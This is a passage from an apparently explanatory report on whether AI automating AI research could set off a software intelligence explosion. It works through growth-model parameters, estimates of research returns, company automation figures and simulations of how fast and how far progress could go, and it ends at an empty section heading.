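Past data are unlikely to settle the value of σ, because companies hired researchers and bought chips at the same time. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill argue that the best way forward is to experiment on research itself. One of their proposals is to give researchers randomly chosen amounts of compute and compare how much progress they make. Randomization would keep companies from skewing the results by giving more compute to teams they already considered promising.

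Cunningham and colleagues propose randomly varying both labour and experimental compute. They acknowledge that this would be expensive and suggest two cheaper versions. A company could use AI labour in place of human labour, or ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, twice the compute, or both.

The manager survey would help estimate the weights of labour and compute, but it would provide very little information about σ. The table shows the expected rise in research effort when labour grows and compute stays constant, assuming equal weights (own calculation).

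| Increase in labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 10 times | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |

No manager could reliably tell a 33 per cent gain from a 46 per cent gain. With 100 times as much labour, the difference would be obvious even in a small trial. Hiring that many people is impractical, but a company could give one team 100 times as much AI labour as another for a few weeks. Both teams would need the same number of chips for experiments, not counting the chips that run the AI researchers.

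Today's agents are poor substitutes for good researchers on some tasks, so a disappointing result from such a trial might reflect their limitations rather than a shortage of experiments. A few weeks might also be too short for a team to learn how to use so much labour, which is the adjustment that Jones thought raises σ over time. A trial with small models could miss the need for near-frontier experiments, so a company would have to check whether the improvements also worked at a much larger scale.

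In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed randomised trials of this kind among the data they hoped AI companies would provide. METR's NanoGPT test is a partial substitute because it measured how progress changed as agents spent more. But spending on thinking and spending on experiments rose together, so the test cannot separate their effects.

Companies may already be producing more informative data in their ordinary work. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement from July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The share probably started very small, and coding is only one part of research. But if some teams adopted the agents much earlier than others while their experimental compute stayed about the same, OpenAI could compare the teams' progress to get a first idea of how much additional AI labour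 can achieve without additional experiments.

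## How much of AI research AI can do

Most estimates of r assume that AI already does all of AI research. People still do much of it, and some tasks may take years to automate. A software loop might still sustain itself if AI kept taking over the remaining work fast enough.

### Capability and efficiency

Karthik Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, works out how fast is fast enough in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. Capability here means the share of research tasks AI can do, and efficiency means its output per unit of inference compute on those tasks. Unlike in ordinary usage, a model that already writes code becomes more efficient, not more capable, when it starts writing better code with the same compute. It becomes more capable only when it takes on a task that people previously had to do.

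Tadepalli separates the quantity of researchers from their quality because, under the ordinary growth law, enough mediocre researchers can replace a brilliant one. In Tadepalli's model, quantity can still make up for quality within a task, but no amount of AI labour on one task can make up for neglecting another.

The model has a fixed number of human researchers and a fixed stock of chips. AI can do a share f of the tasks, people can do all of them, and σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is below 1. Research effort therefore has two upper limits. It cannot exceed the total supply of labour, human and AI together, and it cannot exceed what people would achieve if AI did its share of the tasks instantly:

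ceiling = human labour / (1 − f)^(1/(1−σ))

Tadepalli sets σ at 0.61, the value used in GATE. At that value, halving the share of tasks left to people raises the ceiling almost sixfold. The table applies Tadepalli's formula to a human team whose research effort without AI is 1 (own calculation).

| AI labour (human team = 1) | Effort if AI can do 50% of tasks | 90% of tasks | 99% of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
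| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 11 | 11 |
| 100 | 5.5 | 68 | 101 |
| 1,000 | 5.8 | 207 | 959 |
| Unlimited | 5.9 | 366 | 134,000 |

Large gains in research effort require AI to improve in both efficiency and capability. In the 50 per cent column, where only efficiency improves, going from ten units of AI labour to a thousand adds little because people still have to do the other half of the tasks, which limits the total. In the top row, where only capability improves, effort stays at 2 because the same AI labour has to cover more tasks.

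### Why the last task need not matter

In this model, the share of tasks left to people never reaches zero, but it shrinks by a constant proportion each time the software level doubles. As in the model of Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, progress can therefore keep accelerating if automation advances fast enough.

Tadepalli expresses both requirements as returns, defined in the same way as r. Efficiency returns are how many times the supply of AI labour on fixed chips doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Capability returns are how many times the ceiling doubles for the same increase in effort. Both have to exceed 1, and in the long run the smaller one determines how strongly progress speeds up or slows down.

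Tadepalli estimates the returns to efficiency research with the usual shortcut of dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research staff. The estimated rates are 0.92 and 0.86 a year, both continuously compounded, so the returns are 1.07. Each doubling of cumulative research therefore makes AI 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the factor of 2 needed to keep progress going.

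The 0.92 is a weighted average of four estimates of efficiency gains on fixed tasks, which range from 0.09 to 1.17. Using only the highest, which measures the cost of running models rather than training them, would give returns of 1.36, and using only the lowest would give 0.10 (own calculation). Tadepalli also measures the growth rates over different periods, mostly since late 2022 for staff but only from April 2024 to November 2025 for gains in running costs.

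### From time horizons to automated tasks

Capability returns are harder to estimate, because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Tadepalli instead uses METR's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled person when a model has a 50% chance of completing it. Clark (2026) reports in *Automating AI Research* that this horizon rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. Clark adds that much of AI researchers' work consists of tasks that take a person a few hours.

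The conversion from horizons to automated tasks has several steps:

1. Assume that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer.
2. Estimate how working hours are spread across tasks of different lengths. Among the longer tasks in METR's collection, the share of hours in tasks above a given length falls as a power of that length, with an exponent of 1.31. Each doubling of the horizon then lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the work still left to people.
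3. Measure how fast the horizon grows. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023, a continuously compounded rate of 1.93 a year.
4. Keep only the part of that growth due to software, which Tadepalli puts at 46 per cent. The rest came from growth in training compute, which would stop on fixed chips. Software alone would double the horizon about every nine months (own calculation).

Dividing by the growth of research staff, and by 1 − σ to turn a shrinking human share into a rising ceiling, gives

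capability returns = (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.5

or 3.45 before rounding the inputs. Each doubling of cumulative research then raises the ceiling about 11-fold.

The exponent is the weakest part of this calculation. It comes from only 15 tasks, which took people from just over four hours to 18.5 hours. If the estimate includes all tasks above one hour, the exponent falls to 0.52 and capability returns to about 1.4 (own calculation). The data include no projects that last for months, and METR now considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. METR's tasks also have automatic scoring, a clear scope and little outside context, unlike a researcher's decision about what a company should work on next year.

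No one has directly estimated σ for research tasks either. If it were zero, extra work on one task could never make up for a shortage on another, and capability returns would again be about 1.4. Either change alone would leave returns above 1, but both together would reduce them to about 0.5 (own calculation).

### An explosion in half the simulations

Tadepalli then drew values for the six inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times.

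| | Central estimate | Median of simulations | 95% range | Share above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Smaller of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

The efficiency and capability returns both exceeded 1 in 49 per cent of the simulations, so these ended in an intelligence explosion. Only the efficiency return was too low in 37 per cent, only the capability return in 7 per cent, and both in another 7 per cent. Tadepalli warns that 49 per cent is not the probability of an explosion, because the figure depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence.

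Tadepalli has more confidence in the finding that efficiency is the likelier obstacle, since it gave the lower returns in 80 per cent of the simulations. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85 per cent of the fastest fifth. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. This goes against the common expectation that a few tasks that are hard to automate will hold progress back. But there is so little data on long tasks that hard-to-automate tasks could still turn out to be the bigger obstacle.

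The model includes only the compute that runs AI researchers, not the compute used for experiments or training, so it cannot show whether a shortage of either would prevent an explosion. Accounting for experiments would lower efficiency returns on fixed chips from 1.07 to about 0.26 (own calculation) if labour and experiments combine by simple multiplication and labour has Ho and Whitfill's weight of one third. The 49 per cent is best read as applying only if AI researchers can largely work around a shortage of experiments.

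Another omission has the opposite effect. In this model, an AI that chose research directions better than any person would only be more efficient at an existing task. Tadepalli notes that this leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman research taste, which other forecasts treat as important.

Both conditions describe long-run growth. A loop could meet them and still be too weak to speed itself up today, when AI adds only modestly to the work of human researchers.

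### The 15 per cent threshold

Cunningham and colleagues test whether the loop is strong enough now. They measure AI's ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark score mentioned earlier. Progress sustains its own acceleration if

returns to research × gain in research effort per index point × 6.5 > 1

The first factor is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year.

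The 6.5 describes how strongly AI's ability responds to better software. Across models, the index rises by about 6.5 points each time training compute grows by a factor of 2.72, or about 4.5 points per doubling. Cunningham and colleagues assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. If some algorithms help mainly at larger scales, as Gundlach and colleagues found, better algorithms would help less on fixed chips.

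With these values, each index point has to raise research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. Doubling software raises the index by 4.5 points, which at that rate doubles research effort. This is the same threshold as in the simplest growth model when returns are 1, where doubling software has to double research effort. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research about 15 per cent more productive.

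No study has measured the effect of one index point directly. As a rough check, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when there was no convincing evidence that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a survey reported in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the document that describes that model's abilities and risks, Anthropic's engineers said that using Claude made them about four times as productive. Spreading a fourfold gain over 16 points gives

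4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

or about 9 per cent a point. The loop would then have a little under 60 per cent of the strength it needs. Reaching the threshold over the same 16 points would have required at least a ninefold gain (own calculation).

### How firm the 9 per cent is

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It is self-reported and covers only labour, which is just one input to research. If labour has a weight of one third and experimental compute has the rest, a fourfold gain in labour raises research effort only 1.6-fold, or about 3 per cent a point. In a 2026 METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4- to 2-fold. Those gains would give only 2 to 4 per cent a point even if research depended on labour alone (own calculations).

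However, the 9 per cent is an average over more than a year, and each point has probably been adding more over time. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight of the 16 points, each would have added 19 per cent, above the threshold (own calculation).

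A different estimate of returns could also change the conclusion. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, covering every stage of building a model, that software improves tenfold a year instead of threefold. Returns would then be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent a point, so even an average of 9 per cent would be enough (own calculation). But if many companies have increased the compute for their coding agents as quickly as OpenAI says it has, total research inputs may now be growing faster than threefold a year, which would imply lower returns.

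It therefore seems more likely than not that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, but this conclusion depends on a few rough numbers. Chan and colleagues also judge that the gains are still below the threshold, but they cite this same work, so their judgement is not independent confirmation.

### Returns to all inputs

In this calculation, Cunningham and colleagues count every research input, including people, experimental compute and the inference compute that runs AI researchers, and weight the growth of each by its share of spending. Their return therefore describes what happens when all of these inputs double together. Chan and colleagues point out that r is lower than this return, because only labour grows on fixed chips. With Ho and Whitfill's weight of one third for labour, a return of 1 would correspond to an r of about one third.

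The calculation by Cunningham and colleagues still allows for a shortage of experiments, which would lower the gain in research effort per index point.

Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a way to estimate that gain without asking anyone how productive they feel. It is the product of two quantities:

gain per index point = extra AI labour per point × share of research spending that runs AI researchers

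Older studies of the trade-off between better models and more computing imply that one index point is worth roughly 15 to 30 per cent more AI labour. Nobody outside the companies knows the second quantity, the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers. For the product of the two to reach 15 per cent, that share would have to be at least half if a point is worth 30 per cent more labour, and practically all if it is worth 15 per cent (own calculation). Cunningham and colleagues think the share is still low compared with spending on staff and experiments. This supports their conclusion about the present without relying on the fourfold claim, although the range of 15 to 30 per cent combines two studies with different tasks and models.

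By the same formula, the strength of the loop would be roughly 1 to 2 if AI did all the research and needed no experiments, since the share would then be 100 per cent (own calculation). The loop could therefore be well below the threshold now and above it later without any change in the returns to research. Experiments would lower that range, because part of the spending would still go to them.

### What companies and surveys report

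Many of the figures that AI companies publish measure how much they use AI rather than how much faster their research goes. According to Chan and colleagues, the share of Anthropic's approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. Anthropic says that each engineer merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Its engineers estimated their own speed-up at only half that, which suggests that much of the extra code does not produce extra progress.

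OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how AI contributes to research inside the company, which aims to build an automated AI researcher. *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents can now complete clearly specified research tasks that would take an experienced person a few days. OpenAI calls this its "automated research intern" milestone. By mid-August, its researchers were running 3.1 days of agent work for every day of their own work.

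Those 3.1 days are not equivalent to three additional researchers. Agents may spend much of the time on unsuccessful attempts or on experiments that a person would have judged not worth running. People also had to intervene in over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours, Help Net Security reported in September 2026.

METR does not sell the tools its survey covers, but the respondents were still judging their own productivity. People have trouble estimating how long the same work would have taken without AI. They may also use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, which makes them feel more productive without speeding up their most important work by the same amount.

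### Evidence from trials and tests

A randomised trial can avoid part of this problem, and METR ran one in early 2025. It recruited 16 experienced developers of large open-source projects, who supplied 246 real tasks from their own code. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task, and found that AI made them slower. This is stronger evidence about their work than a survey would have been, but it is weak evidence about the agents of late 2026. The developers also worked on mature software that most of them had known for years, where an AI's lack of background knowledge matters most.

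METR repeated the study in late 2025 with 57 developers, but warned that the participants had been selective about which tasks they submitted and that their time records were unreliable. Neither trial measured whether using AI speeds up research at AI companies.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out a similar gap in benchmarks, most of which test software engineering, while few cover the choice of research ideas. It is also unclear how much a higher-scoring AI would raise productivity at a real company, where people have to fit its work in with the rest of the company's work.

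The existing results are uneven. Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models usually beat people given 8 to 40 hours on optimisation problems, but often fail at complex debugging. According to Chan and colleagues, GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. They also describe an automated system that came up with research ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. Workshops can have looser standards than the main conference, so acceptance is better evidence that AI can carry out a whole project than that the project was worth doing.

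In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), the writer Ramez Naam interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. That would fit a pattern in which AI improves quickly at well-defined work but not at the less tidy parts of research. Even if he is right, research could still speed up, because companies can get more of it from the same abilities by running more agents.

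### What 26 per cent automation would mean

Anthropic publishes the figure closest to Tadepalli's measure of capability. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic divided its model research and development into 378 kinds of task, weighted each kind by staff time, and rated how far AI had automated it. The share of this work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1 per cent in early 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings and published only the totals, so outsiders cannot check the ratings.

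Tadepalli's formula gives a rough estimate of the effect on research. Suppose AI can do 26 per cent of the tasks, as at Anthropic, and supplies 3.1 times as much labour as the human team, as at OpenAI. Research effort would then be about 1.9 times what the people could achieve alone, and unlimited AI labour would raise it only to 2.2 times. With λ at 0.7, 1.9 times the effort would speed up progress by about 60 per cent (own calculation). This estimate combines figures from two companies and treats a day of agent work as equal to a day of human work, which probably overstates AI's contribution. It also ignores experiments and AI's partial help with the other 74 per cent of tasks.

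A speed-up of that size would fit Anthropic's own finding, also from September 2026, that there had been no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. It is also compatible with the very high figures for AI-written code, because the tasks that AI cannot yet do alone still limit the overall pace.

But the ceiling rises steeply as AI takes over more tasks. At 50 per cent automation, unlimited AI labour could raise research effort 5.9-fold, and at 75 per cent about 35-fold (own calculation). A company could therefore see little change in the pace of progress after automating 25 per cent of its research and a much larger change after automating the next 25 per cent, provided it also had enough AI labour and enough compute for experiments.

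## How fast and how large an explosion could be

Suppose AI takes over the remaining research tasks and software progress accelerates on a fixed stock of chips. Knowing that r is above 1 doesn't tell us how fast progress would become or how far software would improve before progress slowed. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated both in a simulation that Forethought published in August 2025.

The simulation begins when a company deploys AI that can do all of the company's AI research. From then on, the company's compute stays constant and only its software improves. Davidson and Houlden express the results in years of total AI progress at the recent pace, and they assume that growing compute and better software each contributed half of that progress. Because the simulated company gets no new chips, it needs about six years' worth of software progress to make three years' worth of total progress.

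### The four inputs

The initial speed-up is how much faster software improves as soon as AI replaces human researchers. Davidson and Houlden suppose that 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, replace each researcher, which gives 900 times as much labour. They assume this speeds up software progress by a factor of 2 to 32, with a median of 8.

That median is lower than most of the estimates behind it. Five AI researchers gave answers implying a 10-fold speed-up when asked about the total, and a 28-fold speed-up when asked about each source of improvement separately. A simple growth model gives 15-fold. In that model, having 30 times as many researchers raises the pace 2.8-fold, while having researchers think 30 times as fast raises it 5.5-fold, because faster thinking does not lead to duplicated work. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower figure because, before full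 automation, weaker AI would have found many of the easiest improvements.

They also cite the thought experiment in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*. It resembles Chan and colleagues' argument about a company with fewer or slower researchers, and it has the same weakness regarding chips.

The second input, the returns to research, ranges from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. To reach the median, Davidson and Houlden started from Epoch AI's estimate of 1.4 for computer vision and doubled it, because better training makes AI smarter as well as cheaper to run. They raised it to 4 to account for improvements made after a model's initial training. They then lowered it to 3 because experimental compute would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers would no longer find easy gains at new scales, and to 1.2 because some of the remaining ideas would be used up by 2030.

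The cut in r from 4 to 3 looks small, because the simulation gives labour and experiments equal weight. If experimental compute used to grow at least as fast as labour, holding it constant should cut r by at least half. The same later adjustments would then bring r to about 0.8 or lower (own calculation). Davidson and Houlden defend the smaller cut by arguing that near-frontier experiments matter most and that growing compute has not allowed more of them. Whether progress accelerates at all in the central case therefore depends on which experiments matter, which is unresolved.

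The third input is the distance to the limits of software, which is between 6 and 16 years of total progress. The last is p, which measures how much parallel labour speeds up progress. Doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace by 2^p, where p ranges from 0.15 to 0.6, with a median of 0.3. That median is a λ of 0.6 multiplied by labour's weight of one half.

### One run, step by step

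Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months. They count any improvement as a doubling if it is worth as much as running twice as many AI researchers, which is why their figure is shorter than estimates based on training efficiency. With an initial speed-up of 8, the first doubling after full automation takes three eighths of a month, or 11.4 days. Two rules then determine the rest of the run:

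next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

next r = current r − starting r / number of doublings to the limit

One year of total progress equals two years of software progress, or eight doublings, so a limit 11 years of total progress away is 88 doublings away. With r at 1.2 and p at 0.3, the first rule multiplies the doubling time by 2^(−0.05), or 0.966, so the second doubling takes 11.0 days. r also falls to 1.186, which makes the next reduction slightly smaller. Repeating these steps gives the following path (own calculation).

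| Doublings completed | r | Next doubling takes | Time since full automation | Total progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 11.4 days | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 1.09 | 9.2 days | 2.7 months | 1 year |
| 15 | 1.00 | 8.6 days | 4.7 months | 1.9 years |
| 24 | 0.87 | 9.7 days | 7.3 months | 3 years |
| 35 | 0.72 | 17 days | 11.7 months | 4.4 years |
| 47 | 0.56 | 67 days | 24.2 months | 5.9 years |

Progress speeds up for less than five months and peaks at only a third faster than on the first day. Most of the 4.4 years gained in the first year come from the initial jump. The second year adds only about 1.4 years more.

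The table shows which inputs matter by changing one at a time and keeping the other three at their medians. It gives the total progress in the first year (own calculation).

| Input | Low value | Result | High value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up | 2 | 1.1 years | 32 | 6.7 years |
| Returns to research (r) | 0.4 | 1.0 year | 3.6 | 11 years (the limit) |
| Distance to the limit | 6 years | 3.4 years | 16 years | 5.2 years |
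| Response to parallel labour (p) | 0.15 | 4.3 years | 0.6 | 4.5 years |

If r started at 0.8 instead of 1.2, the first year would bring about 2.1 years of progress.

### Three years in one, or ten

Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times with values drawn from these ranges.

| Total progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

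They put the chance of fitting three years of progress into one year at about 60 per cent, and ten years at about 20 per cent, but warn against trusting the exact numbers. The 60 per cent figure depends heavily on the initial speed-up. If software kept its starting pace, three years of progress in one year would require a sixfold speed-up, and the assumed range alone gives that a 60 per cent chance (own calculation). Ten years of progress in one year usually requires both acceleration and a distant limit. In 40 per cent of the draws, the limit is less than ten years of progress away, which rules out that outcome.

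The simulation also sets σ between thinking and experiments at 1, so a fixed number of experiments never caps the speed of progress. When Davidson allowed for lower values, he estimated a 10 to 40 per cent chance of a 100,000-fold gain within a year, equal to five years of progress at the recent rate of tenfold a year. The simulated percentages are therefore better read as estimates for the case where experiments constrain progress only mildly.

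Three years of AI progress separated GPT-2 from GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and another three separated GPT-3.5 from OpenAI's o3. Davidson and Houlden also use Greenblatt's estimate of the effect of six years of progress, which is a millionfold increase in effective compute. That increase might turn 30,000 AI researchers at the level of top experts, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, into 30 million that think 120 times as fast. The new researchers would also surpass top experts by about three times the gap between a top expert and a typical one.

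These comparisons assume that capabilities keep rising with effective compute as they have in the past. Ord doubts that this must hold in every field, because even with unlimited effective compute, today's methods might not produce AI that excels where nobody has a clear way to score its work. Forethought has also published an analysis of whether a shortage of data would stop an explosion from accelerating. One worry is that AI needs millions of examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. Its author looked hard for a strong bottleneck and remained sceptical that one exists.

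The central run, with a gain of about 25,000-fold in the first year, lies between the other main forecasts. Erdil and Barnett expected a software-only loop to end before producing a tenfold gain. In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom thought AI could plausibly go from human level to superintelligence within days or weeks. AI 2027's median scenario is faster than most of the simulated runs, and Davidson and Houlden put the chance of an even faster explosion at about 20 per cent.

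One variant of the model matters more than the paper suggests. It starts before full automation and lets AI's contribution grow gradually over five years. The chance of three years' progress in one year barely changes, at 59 per cent, but the chance of ten years' progress in one year rises to 32 per cent. This variant starts with a higher r and further from the limit on software progress, because researchers have not yet used up the improvements that come before full automation.

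### Where the limits come from

The 6-to-16-year range rests on a guess about how efficiently AI could learn, using the human brain as a halfway point. Davidson and Houlden cite an estimate that a person's brain performs about 10^24 operations in a lifetime of learning. They suppose that training the first AI able to do all AI research takes 10^28, or 10,000 times as many. Both numbers are uncertain, so they allow between two and six orders of magnitude for AI to match the efficiency of human learning.

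They then ask how much better than the brain a learner could be.

| Possible improvement on human learning | Assumed gain |
|---|---|
| Learning from far more data than a lifetime supplies | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Studying only relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
| Studying better material | 3 to 300 times |
| Escaping the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the strengths of different people | 3 to 10 times |
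| Using better learning rules than evolution found | 3 to 30 times |
| Sharing information directly between copies | 3 to 10 times |

Multiplied together, these gains come to between 4 and 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden lower the upper limit to 10 because some of the gains may overlap. Adding the 2 to 6 orders of magnitude needed to match the brain gives a total of 6 to 16. Effective training compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so each order of magnitude counts as one year of progress at that rate.

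The largest item relies on a doubtful comparison between the brain and language models. AI developers have found that a language model makes the best use of its training compute with about 20 tokens of text for each parameter. If the brain's 10^14 synapses are its parameters and a person takes in one piece of data per second for 30 years, the brain gets only about 10^9 pieces. It would need around two million times as many to match the ratio for language models, and closing that gap would make its learning about 30,000 times more efficient. But a second of sight and sound may contain much more information than one token, and Davidson and Houlden accept that the best ratio for a brain could be completely different.

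Past software gains are of little use in judging estimates this large. Davidson and Houlden found an example of training efficiency improving a hundredfold over three years, but no examples of much larger improvements. A few of the items in the table could also be larger than Davidson and Houlden assume.

An explosion could stop well short of the best possible software. Ord lists several possible causes, including the limits of neural networks, information missing from the training data, and weaknesses in the AI that starts the process. In the simulation, r declines steadily, which is also a simplification. Returns could collapse early if the remaining improvements required enormous experiments, or stay high until software was within a factor of ten of its limit.

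### When every new model needs months of training

In the central run, software doubles about nine times in the first three months. A frontier training run can take that long, so by the time one finished, the company's best methods would be far ahead of those it had used at the start. Progress this fast needs either improvements that work without a new training run or much shorter runs.

A company can keep improving one model through further training, better tools and more efficient ways of running it. Chan and colleagues consider this a plausible way to avoid long training runs but say it is unclear how far it can go. Ord expects the quickest loops to run out of improvements soon if nothing else about the AI changes. For example, an agent that keeps redesigning its own scaffold will probably find a few gains and then no more.

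A company can instead use some software gains to train models faster. If training becomes twice as efficient, the company can train an equally capable model with half the compute, and so in half the time on the same chips. A doubling used this way does not make the model smarter. The training time also halves only if the chips can still share the work efficiently in a shorter run.

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much retraining would slow an explosion. Suppose software normally has to double five times before the pace of progress doubles. With retraining, it has to double six times, because the company uses one doubling to halve the length of its training runs. Acceleration then takes about 20 per cent longer. If one doubling would otherwise have been enough, the company would need two, so retraining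 slows the most extreme explosions most. Applied to Chan and colleagues' 17-month calculation, the same rule would delay the tenfold speed-up to about 23 months (own calculation).

This assumes that training runs have already become shorter by the time AI does all the research. If full automation arrives suddenly, while training still takes 100 days, the delay is much longer. The note's spreadsheet model starts with software doubling roughly every month and calculates how long software takes to reach infinity, a stand-in for the real limit, whatever it is.

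| Doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Part of the delay comes from using half the company's chips for retraining, which leaves only half for research. Forethought concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish in under ten months unless training runs get shorter beforehand or improvements that need no retraining are large.

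Davidson and Houlden's variant with retraining barely changes their results, but it uses the gentler rule, in which training runs shrink in step with progress. They say their initial speed-up already accounts for training time. The variant therefore doesn't test what would happen if AI took over research while training runs still lasted three months.

### A minimum time for each round

Training time is one example of what Ord calls generation time, the length of one round of improvement. Software can reach an infinite level by a fixed date only if all the rounds together take a finite amount of time and their gains add up without limit.

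Rounds that last half a year, a quarter, an eighth and so on satisfy the first condition, because they add up to one year. Rounds that last a year, half a year, a third, a quarter and so on also become arbitrarily short, but they don't satisfy it, because their total length grows without limit. When the condition is met, even a constant gain per round is enough to make the software level infinite in a finite time. No gain per round is large enough otherwise. For example, if rounds are equally long and each adds the square of the current level, a level of 2 grows to 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million in four rounds, but it is still finite on every date.

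A minimum generation time can slow growth long before the software level would otherwise reach infinity. Suppose each generation doubles the software level, the first takes 90 days, and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. Without a minimum, the level reaches infinity on day 900. With a 30-day minimum, growth is the same for the first 11 generations, which take about 20 months, and then the level doubles every 30 days. By day 880 it has doubled 19 times, compared with 36 times without the minimum (own calculation).

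Ord considers it quite plausible that software progress would begin as exponential growth at the pace of human research, then accelerate while AI shortened each round of improvement. It would then become a faster exponential at machine speed and flatten as software neared a ceiling. If each round added a constant amount instead of a constant percentage, growth in the fast phase would be linear.

The length of each round affects the largest forecasts more than the moderate ones. If a round takes three months, four fit in a year. To produce three years of progress in that year, each round would have to bring nine months of progress, which is demanding but not absurd. To produce ten years of progress, each would have to bring two and a half years. Ord also points out that progress need not accelerate indefinitely to be dangerous, because a constant tenfold speed-up would still produce a decade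 of progress every year.

### Work that has to happen in order

Ord's minimum applies to the length of a round. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) considers how much research labour a company can use at once. More researchers help only if the company can divide the work into different tasks and combine the results.

The growth law accounts for duplicated work through λ but sets no maximum pace of progress, so it allows any pace given enough researchers. Trammell finds this implausible and gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

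Trammell therefore adds parallelization technology, the tools and methods that let researchers work at the same time. Useful research effort is the smaller of the labour available and the labour this technology can put to use. AI research has two such bottlenecks. Training runs and experiments contain calculations that must wait for earlier ones, and more chips allow more experiments without making each one finish sooner. Researchers also have to learn from one another's results and avoid duplicating work.

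The effect on growth depends on how quickly parallelization technology improves compared with the AI workforce:

- If it keeps up with the workforce, nothing changes and the usual condition on r applies.
- If it improves more slowly than the workforce but fast enough to outweigh the rising difficulty of ideas, growth still accelerates, but less sharply.
- If it improves only fast enough to offset that difficulty, growth may be faster than before automation, but it stays exponential.

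To add a simple coordination lag to the growth law, suppose the workforce has already reached the maximum and usable labour rises by s per cent for each 1 per cent rise in the software level. In the fastest case of the first worked example (λ = 1.4, β = 1, and six months for the first doubling), ten doublings take about 23 months if s is 1, 36 months if s is 0.85, and 60 months if s is 0.71, where growth stops accelerating (own calculation). A modest lag can therefore slow growth substantially, even though r is 1.4 in all three cases.

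The limit might not slow progress at first. AI researchers can start with identical knowledge and share code and results without years of training, so Trammell expects automation to cause a large one-time jump in how many can work together. Progress would then accelerate as usual until the workforce outgrew the new maximum. That could happen quickly. Chan and colleagues calculate that, after full automation, today's pace of efficiency gains would grow the AI workforce 100-fold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much, which gave institutions far longer to adapt.

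Nobody has measured how fast parallelization technology improves, so Trammell's argument widens the range of possible speeds but doesn't show that a slow outcome is likely. The limit also applies mainly to adding more researchers. Better research taste or more varied thinking among the researchers could speed up progress without adding more of them. Copies of one model currently tend to share the same biases, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

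### Forecasts of a threefold speed-up

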